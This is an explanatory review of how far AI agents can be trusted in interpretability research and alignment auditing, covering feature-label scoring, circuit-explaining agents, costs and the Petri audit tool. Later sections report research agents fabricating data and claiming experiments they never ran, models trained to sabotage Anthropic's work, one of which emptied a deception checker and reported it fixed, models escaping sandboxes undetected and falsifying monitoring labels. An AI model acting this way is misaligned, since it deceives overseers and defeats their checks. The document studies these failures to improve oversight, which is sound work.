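An audit of the 2023 neuron labels had already shown that a poor label can score high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the texts that matched its label, and the label covered only half of the texts that activated the neuron. When the researchers swapped a neuron's activity for its activity on a different input, they found no evidence that the model used the neuron for the concept in the label.

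They also showed how such labels pass the original test, which used five top-activating texts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share n of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − (1 − n)⁵. When one text in a thousand mentions 2001, that chance is about 0.5%, so the half-wrong label almost always gets a perfect score. Any test that draws its negative examples at random has this weakness, because random texts are rarely near misses.

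Some tests can be passed without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of past fuzzing tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 features of GPT-2. The software had cut each activating snippet to 17 tokens around the strongest response, so the ninth token was almost always marked in those snippets and almost never in the others. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scores 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

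Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. The rule would still score 88.0% if the software had placed the marks in the non-activating snippets at random. There is little sign that the language models were exploiting the pattern, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a score of 84% is poor evidence for a label, because the rule scores 98% without using the label. Current versions of Delphi have a related flaw.

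Chen's better-designed test is more encouraging. On ordinary text cut at random points, predictions by a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it had the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them, so the labels contain information about what activates a feature.

An accurate label doesn't show that the feature matters to the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open research models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels got similar fuzzing scores whether the weights were trained or random. In the smallest models, labels for the trained network scored more clearly above those for the random one. Korznikov,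 Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values during training. Labels for its features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

These two results mean that a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. The labels themselves could still be accurate. Features in Heap and colleagues' random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so "the word Tuesday" can be an accurate label for a feature even in a network that has learned nothing.

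Scores for individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring with different text collections, random draws of snippets, label-writing models and label wordings. Average scores hardly changed. For one model, the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten features with the best detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was still the most stable of the four scores overall. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, was unreliable under every kind of change, including a simple rewording of the label.

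Replacing the scoring model with a person might not help much. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and prediction steps for 30 features, and GPT-5 mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. This suggests the choice of snippets is a bigger problem than who reads them.

### Do newer agents write better labels?

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes a system of several agents that treats each label as a hypothesis. The system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, checks whether the feature responds as predicted, and revises the label up to four times. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. The agents noticed that the texts were in informal French, which the original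 label didn't mention.

Seven measures then ranked the original label against four revised ones. A revised label came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. Claude's result, from only 60 features, is consistent with chance, and GPT-4o mini's original labels came first nearly twice as often as chance would predict. The French example is convincing, but these rates are not evidence that revision helps in general. A better test would compare the original with only the final label, on prompts not used in the revision.

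*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) provides stronger evidence. It presents an agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote words like "cute" and "lovely". To test the description of what activates a feature, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't. Random sampling leaves out such near misses. On 100 features, the agent scored 91.4% on this test, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. Its descriptions of output effects scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an older method.

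Language models did much of the judging here too, but two researchers also rated 40 of the descriptions of how input and output connect. One agreed with the automatic pass-or-fail verdict 95% of the time, and the other 92.5%.

Among features with reliable descriptions of both their input and their output effect, 70.7% had an output effect that differed in meaning from the input. If this holds more widely, a label that describes only the input is incomplete for most features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's figure of seven in 50 is an underestimate. Nobody appears to have repeated their reading of 50 labels with a model from late 2026, so the 38% figure is known to hold only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Delphi.

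### The cost of labelling 16,384 features

The Gemma autoencoder that Parkhamchuk and Payne used has about 16,000 features in a single layer. The table scales each reported cost to 16,384 features.

| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi with Llama 3.1 70B, label only | $0.0002 | $3 |
| The same, with detection and fuzzing scores | $0.013 | $210 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents with GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $100 |
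| The same, projected for GPT-5.4 | $0.124 | $2,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $28,000 |

With Delphi, nearly all the money goes on scoring. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same pattern in a real project, where labelling 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent costs at least 30 times as much as Delphi, even when Delphi's scoring is included, and got slightly lower scores, so it would be hard to justify using it to label a whole layer. It could still be worth using on the few features a project depends on.

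None of these figures include human checking time, which no published study seems to have measured for feature labels. The nearest substitutes are payments to crowd workers who checked labels for neurons in image models. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters per neuron were each paid $0.05 to say whether a description fitted. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking a label against every image in a dataset would cost about $600, and cuts this to about $4 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings better. The raters in that study were wrong about 13% of the time. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando contrast "one researcher-day" with under two minutes for their agents, but that day was spent analysing whole circuits, so it isn't a labelling time.

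In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write labels in a small structured language instead of free prose. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but more concise and consistent, which would presumably make them quicker to check.

Under the break-even rule, if 62% of labels are acceptable, AI labelling saves time when checking a label takes less than 62% of the time needed to write one, ignoring missed errors. This rule is useful for a hundred features but not for a whole layer, where even checking takes too long. At an assumed ten minutes each, writing 16,384 labels by hand would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Checking every AI label for one minute would still take seven weeks. The realistic alternative to an unchecked AI label is therefore usually no label at all, and a label that is right about 60% of the time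 is much better than only a feature number.

A team can still estimate what share of its labels are bad by reading a random sample. If the failure rate is 38%, reading 300 labels would estimate it to within about five or six percentage points. It would also identify about 114 bad labels, but some 6,100 would remain among the labels nobody had read.

### What are the labels good enough for?

Current labels are good enough for search. A researcher looking for features related to deception can search the labels for the word, open the hits and read the snippets. A wrong hit wastes a minute or so. Missed features are harder to notice, because a deception feature with the wrong label doesn't appear in the results. An empty search is therefore not evidence that the model has no such feature. To get around this, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can also search without labels, by running groups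 of prompts through the model and looking for features that are much more active on one group than on the others.

The labels are more useful than their scores for choosing which features to study closely. A team that studies only the top-scoring features may get a different list each time it draws new snippets, so it should at least average the scores over several draws. It also shouldn't discard features because they score badly. Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for features with low fuzzing scores to be easier to explain by their effects on the output, and some of those could be the features a safety team is looking for.

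The labels are not good enough to support safety claims. If a company used a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm, the label might accurately describe everything that sets the alarm off, yet the feature could still fail to respond to half of all harmful requests. In Tian and colleagues' study, 23 of the 1,347 high-scoring features responded to no more than a fifth of the new texts that resembled their own examples. Before relying on the alarm, the company would need to test it on new harmful requests in varied wording and on harmless requests that look similar. To claim that the feature also causes the model to refuse, the company would have to turn the feature down and see whether the refusals stop. These tests are practical for a handful of features. But a claim that a model has no feature for deception would depend on every label in the autoencoder, and no current method can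 support it.

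## Can AI agents work out what the parts of a model do?

A feature label describes what activates a feature. To explain a circuit, a researcher also has to know what each part does with the information that reaches it. The parts are usually *attention heads* and *MLPs*. An attention head carries information from one position in a text to another, for example from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model uses that name again. An MLP processes each position separately. Software can already find which heads and MLPs matter for a given behaviour, so the slow step is working out what they do.

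Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave that step to an agent called HYVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain") in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

### How one agent explained a small circuit

One of HYVE's test cases is a tiny model that reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the list c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two parts, an MLP and an attention head. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received some examples of inputs and outputs and the names of the two parts, but no description of the task.

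HYVE began with the MLP and wrote code to record its output for different letters. The output for "x" was far from the output for any other letter (a distance of about 2.65), while the other letters gave nearly identical outputs (distances of 0.04 to 0.07). HYVE hypothesised that the MLP marks whether each letter is an "x".

The pattern alone doesn't show that the model uses this mark, so HYVE tested the hypothesis with *activation patching*, which runs a model on two inputs and replaces one component's output in one run with the same component's output from the other. If the component carries the hypothesized information, the model should then answer as if the input itself had changed. When HYVE replaced the MLP output for an "x" with the output for a different letter, the result moved about 97% of the way to what it would have been if the letter itself had changed. The reverse swap moved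 it 99% of the way. HYVE accepted the hypothesis and, after studying the attention head, correctly described the whole task as computing a running proportion.

HYVE had more trouble with the attention head. In one description, it wrote that the head gives most weight to positions that contain an "x", but the head actually gives equal weight to all the positions so far and averages the MLP's marks. HYVE planned to test the head by replacing its output with an average value, a form of *ablation* (switching a component off). That would show that the model needs the head, but not which of the two accounts is right.

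When a test contradicts a hypothesis, HYVE writes a new hypothesis, up to three per component. It did this when studying how Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, handles sums of the form A + B + C. One attention head attended mostly to the third number, so HYVE proposed that it carried that number to the end of the sum, where the model writes its answer. But the model still got the sums right with the head switched off. HYVE then proposed that the head is a backup for two others, and the test supported this. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with those two heads switched off and 12% with all three off.

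### Results on 84 circuits with known answers

The letter-counting model belongs to AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark that Khan and colleagues built from 84 circuits with 163 components. Unlike in ordinary language models, the role of each component is known, because the models' makers trained each small model to follow a short program for a task like counting, sorting or matching, with a known part of the model carrying out each step. The circuits average just under two components each, so they are far simpler than most circuits a safety researcher would care about.

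HYVE had to describe the whole task, describe each component's role in words, and give each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a part that detects a property. Two judge models scored each component description 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and the lower score counted. On a subset, these scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Model running HYVE | Role tags right | Quality of component descriptions | Whole-task descriptions right | Code that ran without error |
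|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are "aggregators". A rule that gave every component the most common tag for its type would get 64% right without running any experiments.

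The whole-task scores are a weak measure of understanding too, because HYVE sees examples of what the model does. Its instructions are to trust those examples over its own findings about the components if the two conflict. The component descriptions are closest to what a researcher would want, and their best score is 0.59.

Running HYVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the three commercial models. Khan and colleagues did not measure how long a person takes to explain one of these circuits or to check HYVE's explanation, so there is no break-even rate to compare these scores with.

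### Good guesses and weak tests

HYVE's hypotheses usually followed from its observations. One of the researchers rated this for 17 components, and with each commercial model, HYVE's observations fully supported all but one of the hypotheses. A hypothesis can fit the observations and still be false, so the test that comes next is important.

The tests were worse. Human raters scored each plan from 0 to 2 on whether it would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71, though the raters disagreed often enough that small gaps mean little. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code crashed, which wasted many of its good plans. Claude's code nearly always ran, but it often carried out a test that couldn't settle the question. Many of the crashes came from simple mistakes, such as using arrays of the wrong shape or miscounting positions because of the marker that starts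 each text. Better tools might prevent a good share of them.

Testing made little difference to the scores, which is a little worrying. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, the quality scores for component descriptions fell by 0.01 to 0.07, and whole-task accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. An untested explanation therefore reads almost as well as a tested one, so a reviewer has to look at the experiments to tell which it is.

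Agents also often skip the testing if nobody requires it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, using the same Claude model as HYVE but no fixed procedure. It described the whole task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HYVE did. But it intervened on the model it was studying in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed that model, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

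Barez and colleagues point out that an agent that studies only a model's behaviour can still be useful if its account predicts what the model will do next. They also report that interpretability agents have gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading a model's internals, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

Newer models still make mistakes with evidence. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in September, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received a concept and had to find the feature that best matched it, out of 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B, by writing texts and seeing which features responded. The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding features that respond to the concept but not to similar-looking texts. The best agent scored 92.9 on this, and the expert-chosen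 features scored 98.9. The agents did much worse on steering, which means turning a feature up to make the model write about the concept. The best agent scored 31.5 on steering, compared with 57.8 for the expert-chosen features.

The steering gap is partly due to the set-up. The agents could measure responses during their search but had no tool for steering, and some of the expert features came from a public collection of features already known to steer well.

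Claude Opus 5 did not always act on its own measurements. For the concept "cat", it found a feature that scored 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which scored 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.5, and rejected it because it was only detecting the letters. For Portuguese, the same model wrote one sentence in three languages and chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81), but submitted it anyway. A reviewer who saw both scores would catch this in seconds, but one who read only the conclusion would have no reason to doubt it.

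### Larger models and subtler mistakes

Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE on Llama-3-8B's addition circuit, to see whether it could handle a model that wasn't built to be explained. They worked out the roles of ten components themselves, deliberately including four that look important but make almost no difference when switched off. Three people then judged HYVE's descriptions.

| Model running HYVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
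|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best component descriptions on the small circuits, but here it got seven out of ten wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlates with the answer for a cause of it. That mistake is easy to make with one MLP in the last layer, whose output, translated into words, points strongly towards the correct sum, even though the model still gets 99% of sums right without that MLP. Ten components from a single circuit is a small sample, but the gap between eight right and one right is hard to explain by chance. Scores on small models are therefore a poor basis for choosing an agent for a large one.

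*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting agents choose what to investigate. The system runs on Claude Opus 4.7, draws on a map of 13,000 earlier studies, and passes each project between agents that propose, experiment, verify and revise. In one project, the agents studied how a small open model, Pythia-1B, distinguishes facts from other people's beliefs. For example, if the prompt says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is.

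The agents found one attention head that mattered mainly for James. Switching it off cut accuracy on questions about such beliefs from 86% to 34% but barely affected the model's general ability to predict text. Switching off a different set of heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on the beliefs to 100%.

These interventions are much better evidence than a suggestive pattern of attention. But the second result might have a simpler explanation than a mechanism for belief. Without those heads, the model may just repeat whatever place the prompt mentions. Wang and colleagues also present only successful projects, four in all, so we can't tell how often such a system is right.

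### Why is agreement with published work weak evidence?

One way to measure an agent's success rate is to give it circuits that people have already explained and check whether it reaches the same conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in March with six published circuits, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, they gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single prompt. Both methods produced explanations fairly close to the published ones, and the agent did no better overall.

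The researchers then looked into where the right answers came from. The best-known of the circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they asked Claude about this circuit, without any experiments, it could list the attention heads and what each one does. Its analyses had shown no sign that it already knew this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and still got some heads wrong.

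To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled values into the experimental results. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was noise, so Claude was making some use of the evidence. Below that level the noise did little harm, but the experiment can't show whether this was because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the real pattern was still visible.

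Claude could guess something close to the published mechanism for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, without remembering that mechanism or running any experiments. Researchers have explained few circuits in this much detail, and those few tend to work in ways that a well-read model would guess first.

The published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original scoring would have marked down an agent that noticed this.

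An agent can reach the published conclusion because it has read the literature, or a different one because it has found a mistake there. Comparing conclusions also gives no credit for good experimental design, which a team would depend on when studying a new model with no literature. Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of agents recalling published answers by leaving the Mary-and-John task out of their benchmark and taking their Llama circuit from a paper that appeared after the commercial models' reported training cut-offs.

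Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score groupings of heads from −1 to 1 by how well the heads in each group belong together. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. On every circuit tested, the agent's average was better than random and worse than the experts' score. The check covers only the grouping, so an agent could group heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

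### Hypotheses that experts like and tests reject

Agents can also suggest what to look for. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's behaviour changes as it learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They collected hypotheses from three sources. For the first, language models summarised hundreds of games and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote hypotheses from the summaries. The second was individual sparse autoencoder features that became more or less active during training, and the third was groups of these features that a language model had put together.

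Three experts on AI Diplomacy judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring. Separately, judge models received two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to identify which was which. A hypothesis passed if giving it to the judge models made them significantly more accurate.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts found worth exploring | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
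| Summarising model | 90% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Groups of features | 85% | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The ideas the experts preferred did worst. A researcher who followed up the summarising model's ideas would find that about one in five held up, far fewer than they would expect from reading them.

The test is somewhat unfair to that source because its hypotheses tend to be about strategy over a whole game, such as proposing a pact while planning to attack the same country, and the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. With only three passes out of 14, the true pass rate could also be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. Even so, the experts' approval poorly predicted which hypotheses would help anyone tell the excerpts apart.

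Yan and colleagues repeated the exercise with 32 people, who gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses. Knowing that the model increasingly divides the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Knowing about its use of foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. The hypothesis about a growing focus on opposing Germany was the only one from the summarising model that helped. Each hypothesis received only about 15 answers, so the figures for individual hypotheses are uncertain.

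The better hypotheses may have a practical use. When Yan and colleagues added ten of them to the instructions of an untrained model, its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which is consistent with 20 games in each condition, but they describe only ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline.

### Daily use at Goodfire

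Benchmarks leave out most of what working with these agents is like. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using them for interpretability research. Goodfire sells interpretability work and released one of its agent tools with the post, so its complaints about the agents are more persuasive than its praise.

In one successful trial, researchers asked an agent to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and it found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's own researchers had already published that feature, so this result also agrees with known work. The agents' broad knowledge helped too. An agent immediately recognises the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a gene's protein-coding stretch, which a machine-learning specialist might not notice.

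The complaints are mostly about agents being too optimistic. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might generate fake data showing the trend it expected. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Some mistook bugs for discoveries and reported 100% accuracy without questioning it. Programming agents can run tests to check whether they have succeeded. A research agent has to judge for itself whether a null result is final or a good result is too good to be true, and Goodfire found that its agents lacked this judgement.

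Mistakes like these take up reviewers' time because they make the write-up, which is the easiest thing to check, less trustworthy. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when the code showed they hadn't. A reviewer who has seen this happen will want to check the code every time. Goodfire uses other models as critics to catch some of these mistakes, and has its agents work in notebooks, which keep the code, results and commentary in one file.

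Goodfire concludes that human checking is the main bottleneck. It also argues that unchecked experiments do less damage than unchecked software because unread results don't stop anyone from working on related questions, though this holds only until someone builds on one of those results.

Goodfire also advises running several agents on the same open-ended question. It considers the effort worthwhile if just one of them finds something useful, but a person still has to work out which one did. If they all agree, Goodfire counts that as replication, though agents running on the same model may well share the same mistake.

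### One to two hours by hand, or five cents

The clearest saving so far is on the narrower job of sorting the features in an *attribution graph* into meaningful groups. Tracing a circuit produces this graph, which shows the features that influenced the model's next word. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that the sorting takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. GPT-5 mini does it for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on a large one.

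In 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Turning these groups down made the model being studied less likely to give the right answer, and turning them up made it more likely, so the groups help compute the answer. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

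Some evidence suggests that AI-written descriptions of such groups can match human ones. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how well each description let a language model predict the group's behaviour. The human and AI descriptions did about equally well on what activates a group (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). The AI descriptions did better on the group's effect on the output, at 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the human ones. But the system wrote several descriptions for each group and kept the one with the best score, which gives it an advantage on that score.

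Nobody has measured how long it takes to check an annotated graph. If sorting one by hand takes 90 minutes and checking takes 30, which is only a guess, a third of the annotations would have to be right for the assistant to save time. GPT-5 mini is probably well above that for questions like the Dallas one, but it may not be for arithmetic.

Patel and colleagues also used the method to search for circuits worth studying. They produced graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5 mini annotate them all, and had GPT-5.4 pick out ten for people to look at, of which two were interesting. In one, the snippet was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Annotating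 all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, too long for a search like this. The researchers reviewed only the ten graphs that GPT-5.4 chose, so they can't tell how many of the other 990 were interesting.

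## How much can AI red-teaming and auditing be trusted without human review?

In red-teaming, a judge model often chooses which conversations people read. It could pass over the only one in which the model being tested sabotages the company that built it, which is a much more serious mistake than missing an interesting graph when picking ten out of 1,000. This matters most in an *alignment audit*, a broad search for worrying behaviour in a model, usually before its release.

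### How Petri runs an audit

Petri is a free auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers also use it to score training methods.

A researcher first writes *seed instructions*, which are plain-English descriptions of a situation to test. For example, a seed might put a model in charge of monitoring email at a fictional company to test whether it would resort to blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model then plans the conversation, plays the user and invents whatever else the scenario needs, including software tools and their results. The model being tested, called the *target*, responds. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. By default it stops after 30 turns, according to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Finally, a judge model scores the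 transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy, and a person reads the transcripts with the worst scores.

Anthropic says testing a hypothesis with Petri takes "only minutes of hands-on effort", though its announcement doesn't include a timed comparison with manual work. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each transcript.

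Neither announcement reports how often the judges agree with human readers, which a team would need to know to decide how much to read for itself. Anthropic itself advises combining the scores with careful reading of the transcripts.

### A judge that is usually wrong can still save time

Suppose an audit produces 10,000 transcripts and the target misbehaves in 1% of them. The judge catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (These numbers are illustrative.)

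| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 15% of the flags are correct, because harmless transcripts far outnumber bad ones. But at three minutes each, reading the 585 flagged transcripts takes 29 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 500. The reviewer spends about 20 minutes per bad transcript found instead of five hours, but the team misses ten bad transcripts that weren't flagged.

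If misbehaviour were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and a reviewer would need almost three hours to find each real case. That is still far less than the 50 hours it would take to find one by reading everything. But a reviewer who has rejected fifty flags in a row may start to skim.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests in November 2026 of whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on tasks. The automatic grader marked some of the model's attempts as cheating. On a quick read, these verdicts looked like bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its account differed from those in its code by enough to change what the solution did.

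How much the ten missed transcripts matter depends on what they contain. If the judge's misses are random, it will almost certainly flag some of the transcripts when the same flaw shows up in 20 of them, while a flaw that shows up once has a 10% chance of being missed. But misses often aren't random, and a judge that can't recognise one kind of deception may miss all 20 examples of it.

A random sample of the unflagged transcripts probably wouldn't reveal this. Reading 300 of them would take 15 hours, and there's about a 73% chance that the sample would contain none of the ten missed cases.

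Some collections of transcripts are so large that people can't read even the flagged ones. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed 460,000 hours to review them at three minutes each. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

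An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access had found only three of the four incidents. The agent that gathered the transcripts had left out the set containing the fourth, so even a perfectly accurate judge could not have flagged it.

### Can an agent catch a saboteur alone?

Researchers can measure what an audit misses more directly by planting a flaw and checking whether the audit finds it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes three agents tested with planted flaws. One investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and identified the objective in 13% of attempts. Another, a forerunner of Petri, held hundreds of conversations in parallel with models that each had a planted quirk, and uncovered seven of the ten quirks. The third wrote tests for behaviours that researchers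 named, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The agents did much better when they had a narrower job. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for comparing the tools such agents use.

The most informative test for a safety team is a blind experiment by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work, one on examples of blatant sabotage and two on examples that were mostly subtle. Two harmless models served as controls. Anthropic's internal version of Petri then audited all five models with the settings of a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds.

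Samuel Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs and got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Reading 2,100 transcripts at three minutes each would have taken 105 hours.

Without Bowman's review, the audit identified only the blatant saboteur. The judge's summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always picked up the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of averages. All five models behaved erratically at times, so a few clear cases of sabotage hardly changed the averages. Bowman found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

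This suggests that people should spend their time on the worst individual transcripts rather than the AI's overall report. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have exposed every saboteur if the harmless models had behaved as well as the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an auditor can't count on that, because a new model might be erratic whether or not it is a saboteur.

The test was also easy in that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The experiment involved one expert auditor and five models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from late 2026.

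Newer models may be much harder to catch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

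The judge can also give dishonest scores. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic found frontier models falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring. A team that uses one model as both target and judge should therefore at least compare its scores with those from another developer's model, as Petri 2.0 does by using three judges.

### Why is a finding cheap to confirm?

One of the saboteurs received an urgent request to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. It replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. Anyone who can read a little code can see the problem in the transcript within a minute, without having to trust the auditor or the judge. Because checking takes so little time, even a low success rate is enough to meet the break-even rule.

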